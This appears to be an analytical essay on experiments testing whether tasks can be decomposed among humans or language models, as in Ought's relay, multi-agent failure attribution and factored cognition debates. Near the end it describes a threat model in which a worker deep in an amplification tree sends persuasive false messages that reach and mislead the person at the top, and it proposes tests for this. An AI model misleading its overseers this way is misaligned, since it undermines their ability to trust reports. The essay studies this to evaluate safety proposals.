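The arguments clearly helped the judges, who were guessing without them. When they had to choose between true and false at depth 0, they got only 20 of 51 claims right. But the improvement from depth 1 to depth 2 is far too small to be evidence that deeper trees work better, because each of these accuracies has a standard error of almost seven points. Some judges at depth 2 also saw more text, up to 400 characters of subclaims compared with 200 characters of supporting quotations at depth 1.

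The fitted rules also make the results look better than they are. At depth 2, the best rule relied almost entirely on the most sceptical judge's estimate for each step and rejected the claim if that estimate was too low. A rule that used the median estimate and a threshold of 75% had an accuracy of only 0.55. People disagreed widely about the same step, which is a problem when one failed step invalidates the whole argument.

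### Sorting the causes

Ought then reviewed the errors at depth 2 using a different rule, which produced 9 false positives (false claims accepted) and 12 false negatives (true claims rejected). It recorded every cause that seemed to contribute substantially, so one argument can have several causes. The counts and repairs below are Ought's, but the sorting into kinds of limit is an interpretation.

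| Cause | Arguments | Kind of limit | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False claims accepted** | | | |
| Judges missed that key evidence was absent | 8 | Tooling or skill | Allow rebuttals in the expert's own words; train judges |
| Single steps were too complex | 8 | Skill or cost | More practice; smaller steps in larger trees |
| Evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 | Tooling, possibly principle | Allow rebuttals in the expert's own words; train judges |
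| Claim was not clearly false | 3 | Faulty test question | Have several people check claims |
| Rebuttals were badly chosen | 2 | Skill | Check rebuttals |
| **True claims rejected** | | | |
| Evidence was ambiguous or too indirect for a small tree | 6 | Cost, possibly principle | Build deeper trees |
| Claim was not clearly true | 5 | Faulty test question | Have several people check claims |
| Argument gave unclear evidence | 3 | Skill | Check arguments |
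| Claim was badly defined | 3 | Faulty test question | Check arguments |
| Subclaims were too specific | 3 | Skill | Check arguments |

The rules were partly responsible for the most common cause of false positives. In one argument, the claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and nothing in the argument linked the excitement to the politics. The judges didn't notice this gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotations, and nobody can quote what a review doesn't mention. A sentence in the expert's own words might have been enough to expose the gap.

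#### Evidence that doesn't fit in a quotation

The best candidate for a limit in principle is evidence spread over a whole review. A review might have 5,000 characters, while a step's supporting quotations and its rebuttal quotations were limited to 200 characters each, or 4% of the review. As Ought describes the problem, a false claim may look more than 60% likely given only a short quotation and less than 10% likely given the whole review, but no short passage from the review lowers the probability that far.

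One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. Details elsewhere in the review made this clear, such as one activist having graduated from college, but they were hard to condense into one short quotation. The quotation rule seems to be the main obstacle here. An expert could have written in fewer than 200 characters that the words refer to immature adults and that one activist is a college graduate. The judge would have to trust this statement, but another judge could check it against the relevant passage, which would add a step.

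A review's tone is harder to judge in pieces. Another review praised a film without ever calling it good. One paragraph described the small humiliations of its main character, Ruth, who deals with an old racist at work, gets stuck behind a smoking truck and has the plot of her new book spoiled by a stranger. Ought found the paragraph positive as a whole, although no single sentence conveyed much about the film's quality. If 25 judges each rated 200 characters of such a review and an aggregator averaged their ratings, many judges would see only an unpleasant event, and the average could easily be wrong.

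The study doesn't establish a principled limit, although one would look like this. The quotation rule and the maximum of two levels were choices made for this protocol, and another protocol could change both while keeping the 200-character limit. For example, readers could work through the review in order and pass on a short description of its tone. Ought expected deeper trees to help with cases like this one. Unquotable evidence was also rarely the only problem. Ought listed ambiguous or indirect evidence for nine of the 21 errors, but for eight of those it also listed another cause, such as an overly complex step or a badly defined claim.

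Ought had not tried any of its proposed repairs when it published the study and doesn't appear to have reported a rerun since. The causes in the table are therefore hypotheses by people who knew how each case had turned out. A simple first test would be to show new judges the whole review along with the step that failed. If they judged the step correctly, missing context was probably the reason; otherwise, the fault was more likely in the claim or the judges' skill. With four new judges for each of the 21 errors, this would take only 84 readings of a review.

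### A cause is a guess until a repair works

The need for reruns is clearest in recent work on teams of language models, where researchers can restart a failed run from the middle. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first looked at attempts to find the decisive mistake by reading the record of a run. GPT-4o picked the same step as human annotators in 6% of one set of cases, and in 24% after the researchers improved its instructions. The annotators were not a reliable standard either. When Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the cases, they considered the annotators' answer uncertain in 14, and in seven of those found no clear error at the chosen step.

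They therefore tested each suspected cause by making a repair. A model reads the failed run, proposes a mistake and rewrites the instruction or plan at that point. The system keeps everything before the change and runs three times from there. If at least two runs succeed, this supports the suspected cause. If the agents carry out the new instruction in at least two runs but make little or no progress, this counts against it. If the agents can't or don't carry out the new instruction, the test is usually inconclusive.

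In three sets of web research and general assistant tasks, Ma and colleagues tested 234 suspected causes:

| Outcome | Suspected causes |
|---|---|
| Supported | 49 |
| Partly supported | 16 |
| Refuted | 46 |
| Inconclusive | 123 |

Almost as many suspected causes were refuted as supported, although a model had identified each as plausible after reading the record. In one case, the suspected cause was that a web-browsing agent had not found a data file. The repair was an instruction to open the file, which the agent had already done, and the runs failed again.

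The inconclusive cases often stemmed from tooling problems. In one, the agent had to find a link at the bottom of an article but had no command for scrolling to the end. After Ma and colleagues added that command and improved the handling of PDF files, three of the inconclusive cases could be solved. Before these changes, the failures would have fitted the theory that the task was too hard to divide between a planner and a browsing agent.

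A successful rerun can also be luck. If an unchanged system would succeed 30% of the time when restarted from the same point, at least two of three runs will succeed about 22% of the time even if the repair does nothing. The risk is greater when one success is enough. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tried three replacements for each suspicious step and held the step responsible if any of them led to success. With the same 30% success rate, a useless repair would pass this test 66% of the time. To check for luck, one can restart the run equally often without the repair and compare the results.

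Bonagiri and colleagues report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. They reran the later steps only for the programming tasks, where they repaired 41.2% of failures. For the other tasks, a model predicted what would have happened. Asking the model to revise its whole answer repaired 80.3% of failures on the programming tasks, so a failure that can be fixed at one step can also have several other fixes. Ma and colleagues likewise found that different changes could independently repair the same failed run, which makes it risky to call any one of them *the* cause.

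Knowing a system well doesn't remove the need for reruns. Bu and colleagues thought they could predict which call in a chain would do worse without the original problem, based on the type of instructions given to that call and the one before it. They recorded their predictions before running two new chains. Of the four predictions that could distinguish their rule from a simpler one, three were wrong and the fourth couldn't be scored, so they went back to measuring one call at a time.

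The same approach would work for Ought's study. To test whether the ban on free-text rebuttals caused the false positives, researchers could have one group of judges work with the ban and another without it, using new claims and a combining rule fixed in advance. In the original study, nine of 25 false claims (36%) got through. If lifting the ban cut that rate to 12%, reliably detecting the drop would take about 46 false claims in each group.

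### When the plan can't be read

*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (Lee and Choi, July 2026) shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of decomposition from those of the tools it relies on. Lee and Choi tested small models as agents that operate a computer, using 361 tasks in the Ubuntu operating system. In the undivided version, a single agent looks at the screen and decides where to click or what to type. In the divided version, a planner describes the next action and a second model turns the description into exact screen coordinates. The planner can also write several plans, and a judging model picks one.

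The divided version succeeded less often than the single agent, with both planners and at every length of screenshot history that Lee and Choi tested, and it used many more tokens. Some failures were format errors. For example, the planner left out a required part of its message or wrote the action outside the expected code block, so the second model never received a usable instruction. Such errors are common in systems of this kind. *MASLab* (2025) attributes between 22% and 57% of one multi-agent system's failures to them, depending on the set of questions, and Anchan and Sen's pilot had similar failures with a single model.

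Raising the number of plans from one to four reduced the format errors and recovered part of the lost success, but the single agent still did better. This doesn't show how much of the loss was due to formatting, because with four plans the judging model can also choose a better idea. A more direct fix would be to force the planner's output into the required format and rerun the tasks with a single plan. Any remaining loss would have to come from something else, such as poor plans, misplaced clicks or screen information the plan left out.

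Lee and Choi's results for single agents show why it isn't enough to count how runs end. When they raised the step limit from 15 to 100, fewer runs ended because the agent ran out of steps. Success rates hardly improved, though, because more runs ended with the agent wrongly declaring the task finished. Someone who had counted only the failures at 15 steps would have blamed the step limit.

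## Comparing human and model decomposers on the same tasks

If a team fails even with perfect workers and a perfect aggregator, someone else might still have split the task better. Nobody can supply a perfect split to check this, so the practical substitute is to have very different decomposers split the same tasks. People and language models are a good pair for this because they have different weaknesses. People get tired and skip details, for instance, while a model may write a fluent plan that includes a step nobody can carry out.

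The full design crosses two kinds of decomposer with two kinds of worker. A person or a model splits each task, and people or models do the pieces, which makes four teams. All four work on the same tasks with the same context limit, message length and aggregator. Suppose the target is 75% correct answers and the teams score as follows:

| | Human workers | Model workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human decomposer | 60% | 85% |
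| Model decomposer | 30% | 80% |

Two teams reach the target, so the task can be split within these limits. The human workers fall short with either decomposer, which suggests that the problem is their skill or their tools. The model's splits score 30 points below the human ones with human workers, but only five points below with model workers. An experiment with only model workers would have shown just the smaller gap. Perhaps the model writes vague subquestions that model workers interpret better than human workers do.

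### Reading the four results

| Teams that reach the target | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| All four | Both decomposers can split the task |
| Only the two with a human decomposer | The model decomposer lacks skill |
| Only the two with a model decomposer | The human decomposer lacks skill |
| Only the two with model workers | The human workers lack skill, knowledge or practice |
| Only the two with human workers | The model workers lack skill, or the format doesn't suit them |
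| Human with human and model with model | Each decomposer's splits suit its own kind of worker |
| None | A principled limit, or a weakness that the teams share |

If one decomposer succeeds and the other fails with the same workers, the task can be split and the failure is a skill limit.

Four failures are much harder to interpret. The second decomposer's failure is new evidence only if that decomposer had a real chance of succeeding where the first one failed. Language models learned to plan from human writing, so both decomposers may choose the same obvious split. For example, both might divide a novel by chapter when dividing it by character would have worked. Four failures would then be hardly more evidence than one. They are also weak evidence if each has its own simple explanation, such as people running out of time and the model writing instructions in an unreadable format. The failures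 support a limit in principle only to the extent that they have no common cause except the task, and no separate causes that somebody could easily fix.

It therefore helps to compare the splits and the results on each task. If the human and the model each solve 40% of the tasks, both miss the target. But if they solve entirely different tasks, one or the other has successfully split 80% of them, and the remaining difficulty is mostly choosing the right split for each task.

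### An expert's split of a financial puzzle

The clearest recent comparison, *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026), includes only model workers. It tested six frameworks that automatically design teams of language models. Anchan and Sen cite it because it found both that the automated teams usually lost to a single model and that a team designed by experts easily beat the single model.

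The experts succeeded on a puzzle that Jwalapuram and colleagues invented. Each problem contains 30 days of share prices for several companies and a list of trades by two to six investors. Every investor has one trade still to complete. The solver must determine who could reach a given profit or loss first, or last. This requires finding the prices of each investor's past trades, calculating the profit so far, working out the price needed for the last trade, looking up the dates with such a price, and comparing the investors.

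In the expert split, one model call reads the problem and lists the investors, their targets and the rule for choosing a winner. For each investor, other calls find the relevant prices and dates, and further calls do the calculations using only those prices and dates. An ordinary program sends out the subtasks and compares the final dates. The baseline below is a single model that answers each problem five times and takes a majority vote.

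| Model | Majority of five answers | Best automated framework | Expert split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.1% | No significant gain | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5 | 57.0% | 63.0% | 96.5% |

The GPT-5 result shows that the puzzle can be split. The short extracts must contain enough information to solve nearly every problem, and GPT-5 can use it. The task itself therefore doesn't explain why the automated frameworks gained at most six points with the same model.

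GPT-OSS-120B used the same split and still failed on almost two thirds of the problems, so most of its errors come from the workers' skill, or from instructions that suited GPT-5 better. GPT-4o's scores are even less informative, because they were no better with or without the split than naming an investor at random, which would be right about 25% of the time given the mix of group sizes. Jwalapuram and colleagues attribute this to persistent mistakes in calculation and in finding the right data. Someone who had tested only GPT-4o could easily have concluded that the expert split was useless.

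#### How far the comparison goes

Part of the gap between 63.0% and 96.5% may come from the program that makes the final comparison in the expert split, which can't make arithmetic mistakes, rather than from the difference between human and model decomposers. Researchers could measure the program's contribution by having GPT-5 make that comparison itself, or by giving GPT-5 a program to calculate with when it works on the undivided problem. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, notes that human-made splits suit tasks with a known procedure but adapt poorly to individual inputs. This puzzle is very favourable to such splits, because it has a known procedure and the people who wrote the expert split also built the problems around its steps.

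The automated frameworks often didn't split the task at all. AFlow searches for good workflows, but half of its 14 final designs asked the same question three times and combined the answers. For this puzzle, MAS-Orchestra chose either debate or a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, and both normally work on the whole problem. The audit shows only that these frameworks failed to find a good split, not that GPT-5 can't write one.

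A small search budget may have contributed too. The ADAS framework normally invents and tests designs for 30 rounds, but because of the cost, Jwalapuram and colleagues stopped after ten when running it with GPT-5 on this puzzle. They also set aside only 16 problems for choosing between designs. An accuracy of 57% on 16 problems has a standard error of about 12 points, so a good design could easily look worse than a mediocre one. ADAS's final design scored 20.2%, far below GPT-5 working alone. A more direct test would be to have a current model write a split in the experts' format, then run it with the same program and workers.

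### Splits written for models, from 2020 to 2026

Researchers were separating decomposers from workers well before this. In *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering* (2020), Perez, Lewis and colleagues trained one model to split a hard question into simpler ones, gave those to an existing question-answering model, and had a third model combine the answers. The decomposer learned without examples of correct splits, yet its subquestions were as useful as those from methods that relied on such examples or on hand-written rules. Because the three models are separate, an experimenter can replace the decomposer and leave the other two unchanged.

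In *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?*, Patel, Mishra and colleagues (2022) split 50 questions from each of eight datasets by hand and gave the subquestions to GPT-3. This raised GPT-3's average score by about 24%, though part of the improvement came from using a calculator for the arithmetic. When GPT-3 wrote the subquestions itself for three of the datasets, it often chose the wrong arithmetic operation for the last step, and many of its splits made no sense. Since people had managed to split questions from the same datasets, this was mainly a limit of GPT-3's skill. On one dataset, the prompt also couldn't fit enough examples, which is a tooling limit that newer models no longer have.

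By 2026 the same kind of help had stopped working for the strongest models. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, gave nine models 1,433 questions that require several facts, without any documents to look them up in. A model drafted most of the splits or translated them from existing ones, and people checked every one. Each model answered the whole question directly, then with all the subquestions in a single call, and then with a separate call for each subquestion. In the last version, the worker didn't see the original question. Two models on two of the six datasets show the pattern:

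| Model and dataset | Whole question | Subquestions in one call | One call per subquestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, Bamboogle | 32% | 59% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1, Bamboogle | 85% | 88% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MuSiQue | 23% | 26% | 26% |
| GPT-5.1, MuSiQue | 54% | 54% | 46% |

The splits nearly doubled the weaker model's score on Bamboogle but made little difference to GPT-5.1's. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.1 scored as well with the subquestions as without them when it had them all in view, but eight points lower when separate calls answered them. The subquestions were therefore sound, and the loss came from answering them in isolation. A call given only "In what city was he born?" with a name filled in can't check that name against the original question.

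Madhwal and colleagues also had Qwen2.5 72B write its own splits. They inspected 120 of these and judged 103 (86%) valid. That is a large improvement on GPT-3's attempts, but workers may not be able to use a split even if it is valid.

#### When the correct split is the wrong one

*Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, by Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), shows how much a decomposition's validity and usefulness can differ. The task is to find a short program from examples of its input and output. One program turns the list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4] by subtracting 2 from every number, keeping the positive results and doubling them. A decomposer predicts the list after the next step, here [7, −1, 2, −2, −1], and a worker writes the operation that produces it.

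Suppose the decomposer predicts [7, 0, 2, 3, −1] instead. No operation that treats equal numbers equally can produce this list, because the two 1s in the input would have to become 0 and −1. The worker therefore can't do anything useful with the prediction, even though three of its five numbers are correct and it looks decent when judged by similarity.

Zenkner and colleagues trained two decomposers for the same worker. The first learned to copy the reference splits, and the second learned to copy them while also earning a reward when its split made the worker's job easier. The first matched the reference splits more often, but the worker wrote fewer correct programs from its splits. With the second decomposer's splits, the worker also solved some tasks that it failed with the reference splits. Fewer than 2% of those solutions matched the reference program.

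If human splits in the crossed design work for people but fail for models, the human decomposer may be competent but have written for a different reader. Before blaming either decomposer, experimenters should let it practise with the workers it will write for. For the same reason, results from "correct" subtasks written by an expert may underestimate what the best split could achieve.

A fixed program can also be a decomposer. In *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters scored 5% at working out which object an instruction refers to, and 91% after a program divided the work. Much of the model's trouble had been with format. In one set of 88 attempts at the undivided work, 51 contained no readable operation. With the program, the model no longer had to write complete operations, so the program did some of the work as well as dividing it.

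The paper concludes that one task in the same study, naming a shape from a description of its features, does not decompose. The small models scored between 67% and 89% on it, and two of the strongest models scored 100%. Under the definitions used here, this isn't a principled limit, because a single able worker can do the whole task within the context limit and nobody needs to split it.

### Programming in fifteen-minute pieces

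None of these studies used human workers. The best evidence on people doing short programming jobs comes from Aghayi and LaToza's *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*. As in Ought's relay, programmers had only minutes for each piece of work, but these programmers had software built for the purpose.

Aghayi and LaToza recruited 28 programmers with a median of four years' experience and randomly assigned 14 to work alone with their usual tools and 14 to work in two crowds of seven. Everyone had 205 minutes to write the same functions behind an online shop. Those working alone chose tasks from a list and could read the whole program. A crowd member received the description and code of a single function and had 15 minutes to pick one missing behaviour, write a test for it and then program it. Other crowd members reviewed the result and accepted or rejected it.

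A hidden set of tests checked 39 behaviours:

| | Working alone | Crowd of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours that worked | 5.3 | 29.5 |
| Behaviours per person per hour | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Minutes to finish a first task | 164 | 44 |
| Code quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Four reviewers who didn't know how the code had been produced scored its quality, and the difference between the scores is not statistically significant. Each crowd member completed about 25% fewer behaviours per hour than a person working alone, a slowdown factor of about 1.3. Some of the extra effort went into rewriting. The crowds rejected 40% of the contributions they reviewed, and only 54% of the submitted code remained at the end.

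The slowdown would probably be larger in a longer project. People working alone needed most of the session to finish one task, partly because they had to learn how the program was organised, which they would not have to do again the next day. The crowd's first tasks were also smaller, with seven lines of code compared with 51. With only two crowds, the team results could easily differ if the study were repeated.

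Even so, a factor of 1.3 is far better than anything in Ought's experiments, and it shows that people can program in short turns without seeing the whole. It is unclear how much of this is due to the software, because nearly everything else also differed from the relay. Online shops are familiar and need no mathematical insight. Most importantly, the researchers had already divided the program into functions and described what each should do. Both groups benefited from the descriptions, but the crowds also received the outline of each function, and the experiment didn't measure how much work this preparation took. Aghayi and LaToza mention another project in which two people prepared for two weeks before six workers programmed for four weeks. If everyone worked full time, that is four person-weeks of preparation for 24 of programming, though the preparation includes design work that any project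 needs.

In the crossed design, this is a success for a human decomposer with human workers. The team with a model decomposer would be easy to add. A model could write the function descriptions for half of the program, and crowds could work on both halves with the same software.

### What models bring to the task

When a model team succeeds where a human team failed, it may have had advantages other than a better way of dividing the task. The most serious is that a model may remember the answers. Project Euler's problems have been public for years, and solutions to many of them are easy to find, so a model may have read them during training. If the first worker in a relay remembers the answer and writes it down, the relay succeeds without dividing the problem. We shouldn't assume that this happens, but a test on public problems can't rule it out.

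Freshly generated problems largely remove this danger. Jwalapuram and colleagues used a program to generate their puzzles from real share prices, and Anchan and Sen generated their ledgers similarly. A model may still know the general method for such problems, but it can't have memorised the answers.

Workers with a lot of general knowledge need much less from a message. Without any documents, GPT-5.1 answered 72% of the questions Madhwal and colleagues used from the FRAMES dataset, while the small model Llama 3.1 8B answered 9%. A relay player who reads "use a sieve here" may have to look up how to find prime numbers with a sieve, while a model can write the code at once. A limit in principle has to hold for every possible worker, so a model that succeeds by using general knowledge can still refute it, but one that only remembers the answer to the particular problem can't. General knowledge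 still matters for explaining why people failed, since better notes may not help a person who lacks the mathematics.

Equal time limits are misleading because language models read faster than people. According to *FrontierFinance* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 drafted financial models about 20 times faster than human analysts, although the drafts had serious errors in how the calculations fitted together. Ten minutes is tight for a person reading ten pages of notes but barely constrains a language model. Human and model teams should therefore have the same limit on how much text each worker may read, with a separate allowance for thinking.

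The last advantage models have is that once somebody has written good instructions, every model worker can receive them with no further effort, while each new person has to learn the task. Aghayi and LaToza's crowd members spent an average of 18 minutes on tutorials and another 13 getting to know the software. A fair comparison would train the human workers first and count only what they do afterwards.

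### Running the relay again with models

The 2018 relay could now be repeated cheaply with models, as one part of a crossed experiment. The main change is to separate planning from working. Ought's players did both, so nobody could tell which they did badly. In the new version, a planner, who can be a person or a model, writes a short plan and revises it every few turns from the workers' notes. The planner has the same context limit as the workers.

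The problems should be new, require an insight and then a program, and have answers the experimenters can check. The experimenters should first check that a single agent that sees everything can solve each problem with the relay's total budget, since otherwise the problem may be too hard. They should also exclude problems that one worker can solve in a single turn, since those don't need a relay. A worker using a current model could probably solve many Project Euler problems that way, so the new problems have to be harder or the model smaller.

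A person who reads 240 words a minute can read 1,200 words, or about 1,600 tokens, in half of a ten-minute turn. That could be the reading limit for every worker, human or model, covering the problem, the notes and any code. The program would soon outgrow this limit, so workers would request individual functions and leave a test with each one. Teams could have up to 5, 20 or 80 turns, to show whether a larger budget helps. Recording which workers run out of tokens would also be useful, because these failures otherwise look like mistakes in reasoning. In Anchan and Sen's ledger experiment, 5.1% of the single agent's calls ran out of tokens, compared with 0.13% of the team's.

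About 40 problems would be enough to distinguish a success rate of 30% from one of 60%. Distinguishing 40% from 50% would take nearly 400. The same teams should also attempt published Project Euler problems of similar difficulty.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Model workers succeed with a model's plans | Such problems can be split, and the model can do it |
| They succeed only with human plans | The problems can be split, but this model lacks the skill |
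| They succeed with 80 turns and fail with 20 | A budget of 20 turns was too small |
| They succeed only on published problems | They probably remembered solutions |
| Human workers fail with plans that work for models | People lacked skill, knowledge or practice, or the plans didn't suit them |
| Every team fails and the single agent succeeds | A principled limit is more plausible, if the plans were really different |

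In the last case, the next step would be to allow longer notes and try other formats, since all the teams share the same reading limit and software.

The human teams are expensive, so it makes sense to run the model workers first. With 40 problems and 20 ten-minute turns per problem, each human team would need about 133 hours of work, almost three times as much as Ought's whole relay. If the models succeed on new problems, that would show that problems of this kind can be split under these limits. It wouldn't explain why Ought's players failed, because the models differ from them in skill, knowledge, speed and practice. To find that out, people would have to play again, half with a plain shared document and half with the new software.

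## How much a failed experiment can show

A new relay might fail as the first one did. The more likely that failure would be even if the problems can be split, the weaker it is as evidence of a limit in principle.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence, puts numbers on this. Let q be the belief in a principled limit before the experiment, and let f be the chance that the experiment fails even though the task can be split. A principled limit makes failure certain, so after a failure the belief becomes

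q / (q + (1 − q) × f)

| Chance of failing anyway (f) | Belief after a failure, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 51% | 21% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 10% | 91% | 71% |

Failures that are each weak evidence can add up, but slowly. Forty-five failures at f = 95% count as much as one at f = 10%, and only if they have no shared cause, such as confusing notes.

A success within the rules refutes the limit, whatever f is. But if the limit is as likely to exist as not, an experiment with f = 95% succeeds only one time in 40. It may still be worth running if a success would be valuable enough, as long as nobody expects to learn much from a failure.

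### The relay as a set of interrupted runs

Ought's players left most problems before solving them, so most of the observations are what statisticians call censored. Similarly, when a medical trial ends, doctors know that the patients still alive have survived at least that long, but not how much longer they will live.

For some of the problems, Ought listed rough solo times beside the relay times. The relay took about 1.1 to 2.3 times as long as one person would need on the problems it solved. On the unsolved ones, the players stopped at about 3.7 to 7.4 times the solo time. These failures therefore rule out only slowdowns smaller than the point at which the players stopped. Where they stopped at 7.4 times the solo time, the relay could have needed 8 times or 800 times as long as one person, or perhaps no relay could ever finish.

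These multiples are only as accurate as the solo times. The 41 turns on Pandigital Step Numbers come to about 410 minutes. If one person needs 90 minutes for the problem, the relay stopped at about 4.6 times the solo time. If one person needs 20 minutes, it stopped at about 20 times.

Averaging the slowdown over only the solved problems would overstate how well relays work, because players are most likely to finish the problems with a small slowdown before they leave. Counting every unsolved problem as impossible would have the opposite effect.

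The average of about seven turns per problem was also very low. For a problem that takes one person 55 minutes, the middle of Goldhaber and Evans's range, seven turns are enough only if the slowdown factor is 1.3 or less. A factor of five would require about 28 turns, and a factor of ten would require 55, more than the longest chain had. Somebody who believed that relays multiply the work by ten should therefore have expected almost the same results as somebody who believed they can't solve such problems at all, so f in the formula above is close to 1.

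The results do count against the more optimistic view that inexperienced strangers can take over from each other with almost no loss. If the 40 problems are a fair sample, solving four of them also makes a success rate above 22% unlikely for this protocol, these players and this budget. Testing more problems would have made that estimate more precise but would not have shown why the rate was low.

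### What companies already show

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, drew a much stronger conclusion in 2022. In a deliberately one-sided piece, which he said conveyed his intuitions rather than his considered view, he argued that the relay had gone exactly as experience with companies would suggest. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating each other's work until someone, usually the same person, ignored the document and solved the whole problem in a single turn.

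If that account is typical, some of the four solutions aren't evidence that anyone split a problem. But the account comes from one player, and another remembered useful handoffs, such as the note asking for a fast test for primes.

Most of Wentworth's evidence came from ordinary work. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows contract law. He expected the two to write a worse contract together than an owner who is also an expert in contract law, and he had seen the same problem with product designers and programmers. Companies still had no general solution, even though they could earn a great deal by finding one, so he thought the results of new experiments were easy to predict.

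Wentworth accepted that production lines and competitive markets split some problems well, but he doubted that people can split problems in general. A plan for alignment would need that general ability if it depends on splitting every subproblem it meets, because a single one that people can't split could ruin the plan.

One reader objected that the most valuable startups nearly all have more than 100 employees, so extra people must be contributing something. Wentworth answered that 100 people can do more in a month than one person, but the question is whether they can still do so when nobody does a large part of the work alone. The reader then pointed out that the example is weak because big companies work on problems that can be split, since otherwise they would have no reason to hire more people. Their successes are therefore a biased sample. Their failures don't prove much about whether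 decomposition fails in principle either, because every company has a limited budget.

#### A prediction from the other side

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had also expected the relay to struggle. Before anyone had played, he predicted that one hard Project Euler problem about cubes would take a relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him, or over 250 person-hours. That is 1,500 players with ten minutes each. The whole experiment used 48 hours, so on his estimate all of Ought's players together could not have solved it. He was more hopeful about 45-minute problems, but thought the fifth player might ignore the notes and work out the answer. This is close to what the participant later described to Wentworth.

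Wentworth recalls that he too expected Ought's experiments to fail. The two men started from opposite views of decomposition but made much the same prediction, so a result they both expected can't settle their disagreement.

Shah argues that the workers in these AI systems would all be trying to do the task, whereas a company's employees often don't share its aims. Good protocols would also be much easier to introduce, because designers would have to work out a protocol only once for all copies of a model, while every new employee has to learn it. Shah suspected that the relay's players would have done significantly better if they had designed a protocol together beforehand.

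His other argument is about size. If each worker can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers. Shah thought the approximation would probably be poor, but that a tree that large could use strategies unavailable to any human organisation.

Wentworth agreed about reusable protocols, but added that if so much depends on them, they should be at the centre of the proposals and somebody should be testing them on people now. The other differences didn't convince him. The workers in most of these plans imitate people, so he expected them to have people's problems. He also argued that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend almost any idea by saying that things might change at a much larger scale. Shah granted that the size of the tree is a reason for optimism only if each larger team does at least slightly better than a smaller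 one.

Shah and Wentworth disagreed much less about small teams. Shah imagined that a group of copies of himself would do far better than he would alone, provided they had time to practise a protocol. Wentworth thought the same about a small team of Wentworths, although he doubted that very many copies would be useful. The main disagreement is over whether the gains continue as the team grows. Experimenters can test this by adding workers in steps, but Ought's relay had only one worker at a time and mostly short chains.

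#### Why free labour might not be enough

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about alignment, asked why shared aims and unlimited free labour would not overcome the problems of real organisations. Economic theories trace much of the inefficiency of firms and markets to people's conflicting interests, and in those models most of the inefficiency disappears if everybody wants the same thing. Dai was also sceptical of giant trees of workers, but thought Wentworth had not justified his confidence.

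Wentworth replied that organisations also suffer from a lack of information. Even people who share a goal have to find out whose work helped and what each job costs. He had worked at startups where about 20 people mostly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

Another participant gave an example from a shared house during the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted each other, but they spent hours each week negotiating what everyone was allowed to do. They then agreed that anyone could take risks by paying the house one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection, and most of the negotiation stopped. The price was useful because people could use it to judge how much their actions affected the others.

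Dai answered that detailed and costly work isn't necessarily a problem if labour is free. On this view, the troubles of Wentworth's startups would come from the cost of labour, and a large enough tree could do the extra coordination.

But Wentworth also described how adding workers could make the answer worse. A worker deep in the tree might ignore their question and send back an urgent message for the person at the top. Persuasive messages would travel further up the tree whether or not they were true, and a larger tree would produce more of them to select from. This could happen even if every worker meant well. Experimenters could test this by planting persuasive false messages in trees of different sizes and recording how often they reach the top. If checks by other workers stopped the messages, the only problem would be cost.

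#### Tasks chosen for what a success would show

Shah gave another reason for caution in a comment on Harth's *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (2020). He thought Ought was looking for tasks that would help make a case for safety if people succeeded at them, rather than tasks whose failure would imply that factored cognition can't work. One example was solving the hardest exercise in a textbook without having read the book. Shah didn't expect a small group to solve such exercises without further tricks, and he believed Ought didn't either. Ought had talked early on about using much larger trees and automating some of the splitting.

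This is a reasonable way to choose experiments if a success would be worth a lot. However, it makes f high by design, so the failures are weaker evidence than Wentworth takes them to be. His argument has to rest mainly on the evidence from companies.

### One failure and several assumptions

In 1906, the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. When Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory, the error was in their assumption that they knew all the planets, not in the theory. They discovered Neptune in 1846. Astronomers also searched for an unknown planet to explain why Mercury strayed from its path, but they never found one because this time Newton's theory was wrong.

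The prediction that a team will solve a task if the task can be split faces the Duhem problem, because it also assumes that the budget, the tools, the workers' skill and the chosen split are all good enough. If each of these four assumptions has an even chance of being true, independently of the others, the team will succeed only one time in 16, even when the task can be split.

Controls can reduce these doubts one at a time. The table shows how belief in a principled limit, starting at 50%, changes if each control raises confidence in one assumption from 50% to 95%.

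| Assumptions that controls support | Chance of success if the task can be split | Belief in a limit after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 52% |
| Budget | 12% | 53% |
| Budget and tools | 23% | 56% |
| Budget, tools and skill | 43% | 64% |
| Budget, tools, skill and split | 81% | 84% |

A single doubtful assumption is enough to explain a failure, so a failed experiment may still show very little after the experimenter has fixed the budget and the software. Most of the improvement in what a failure can show comes from resolving the last doubtful assumption.

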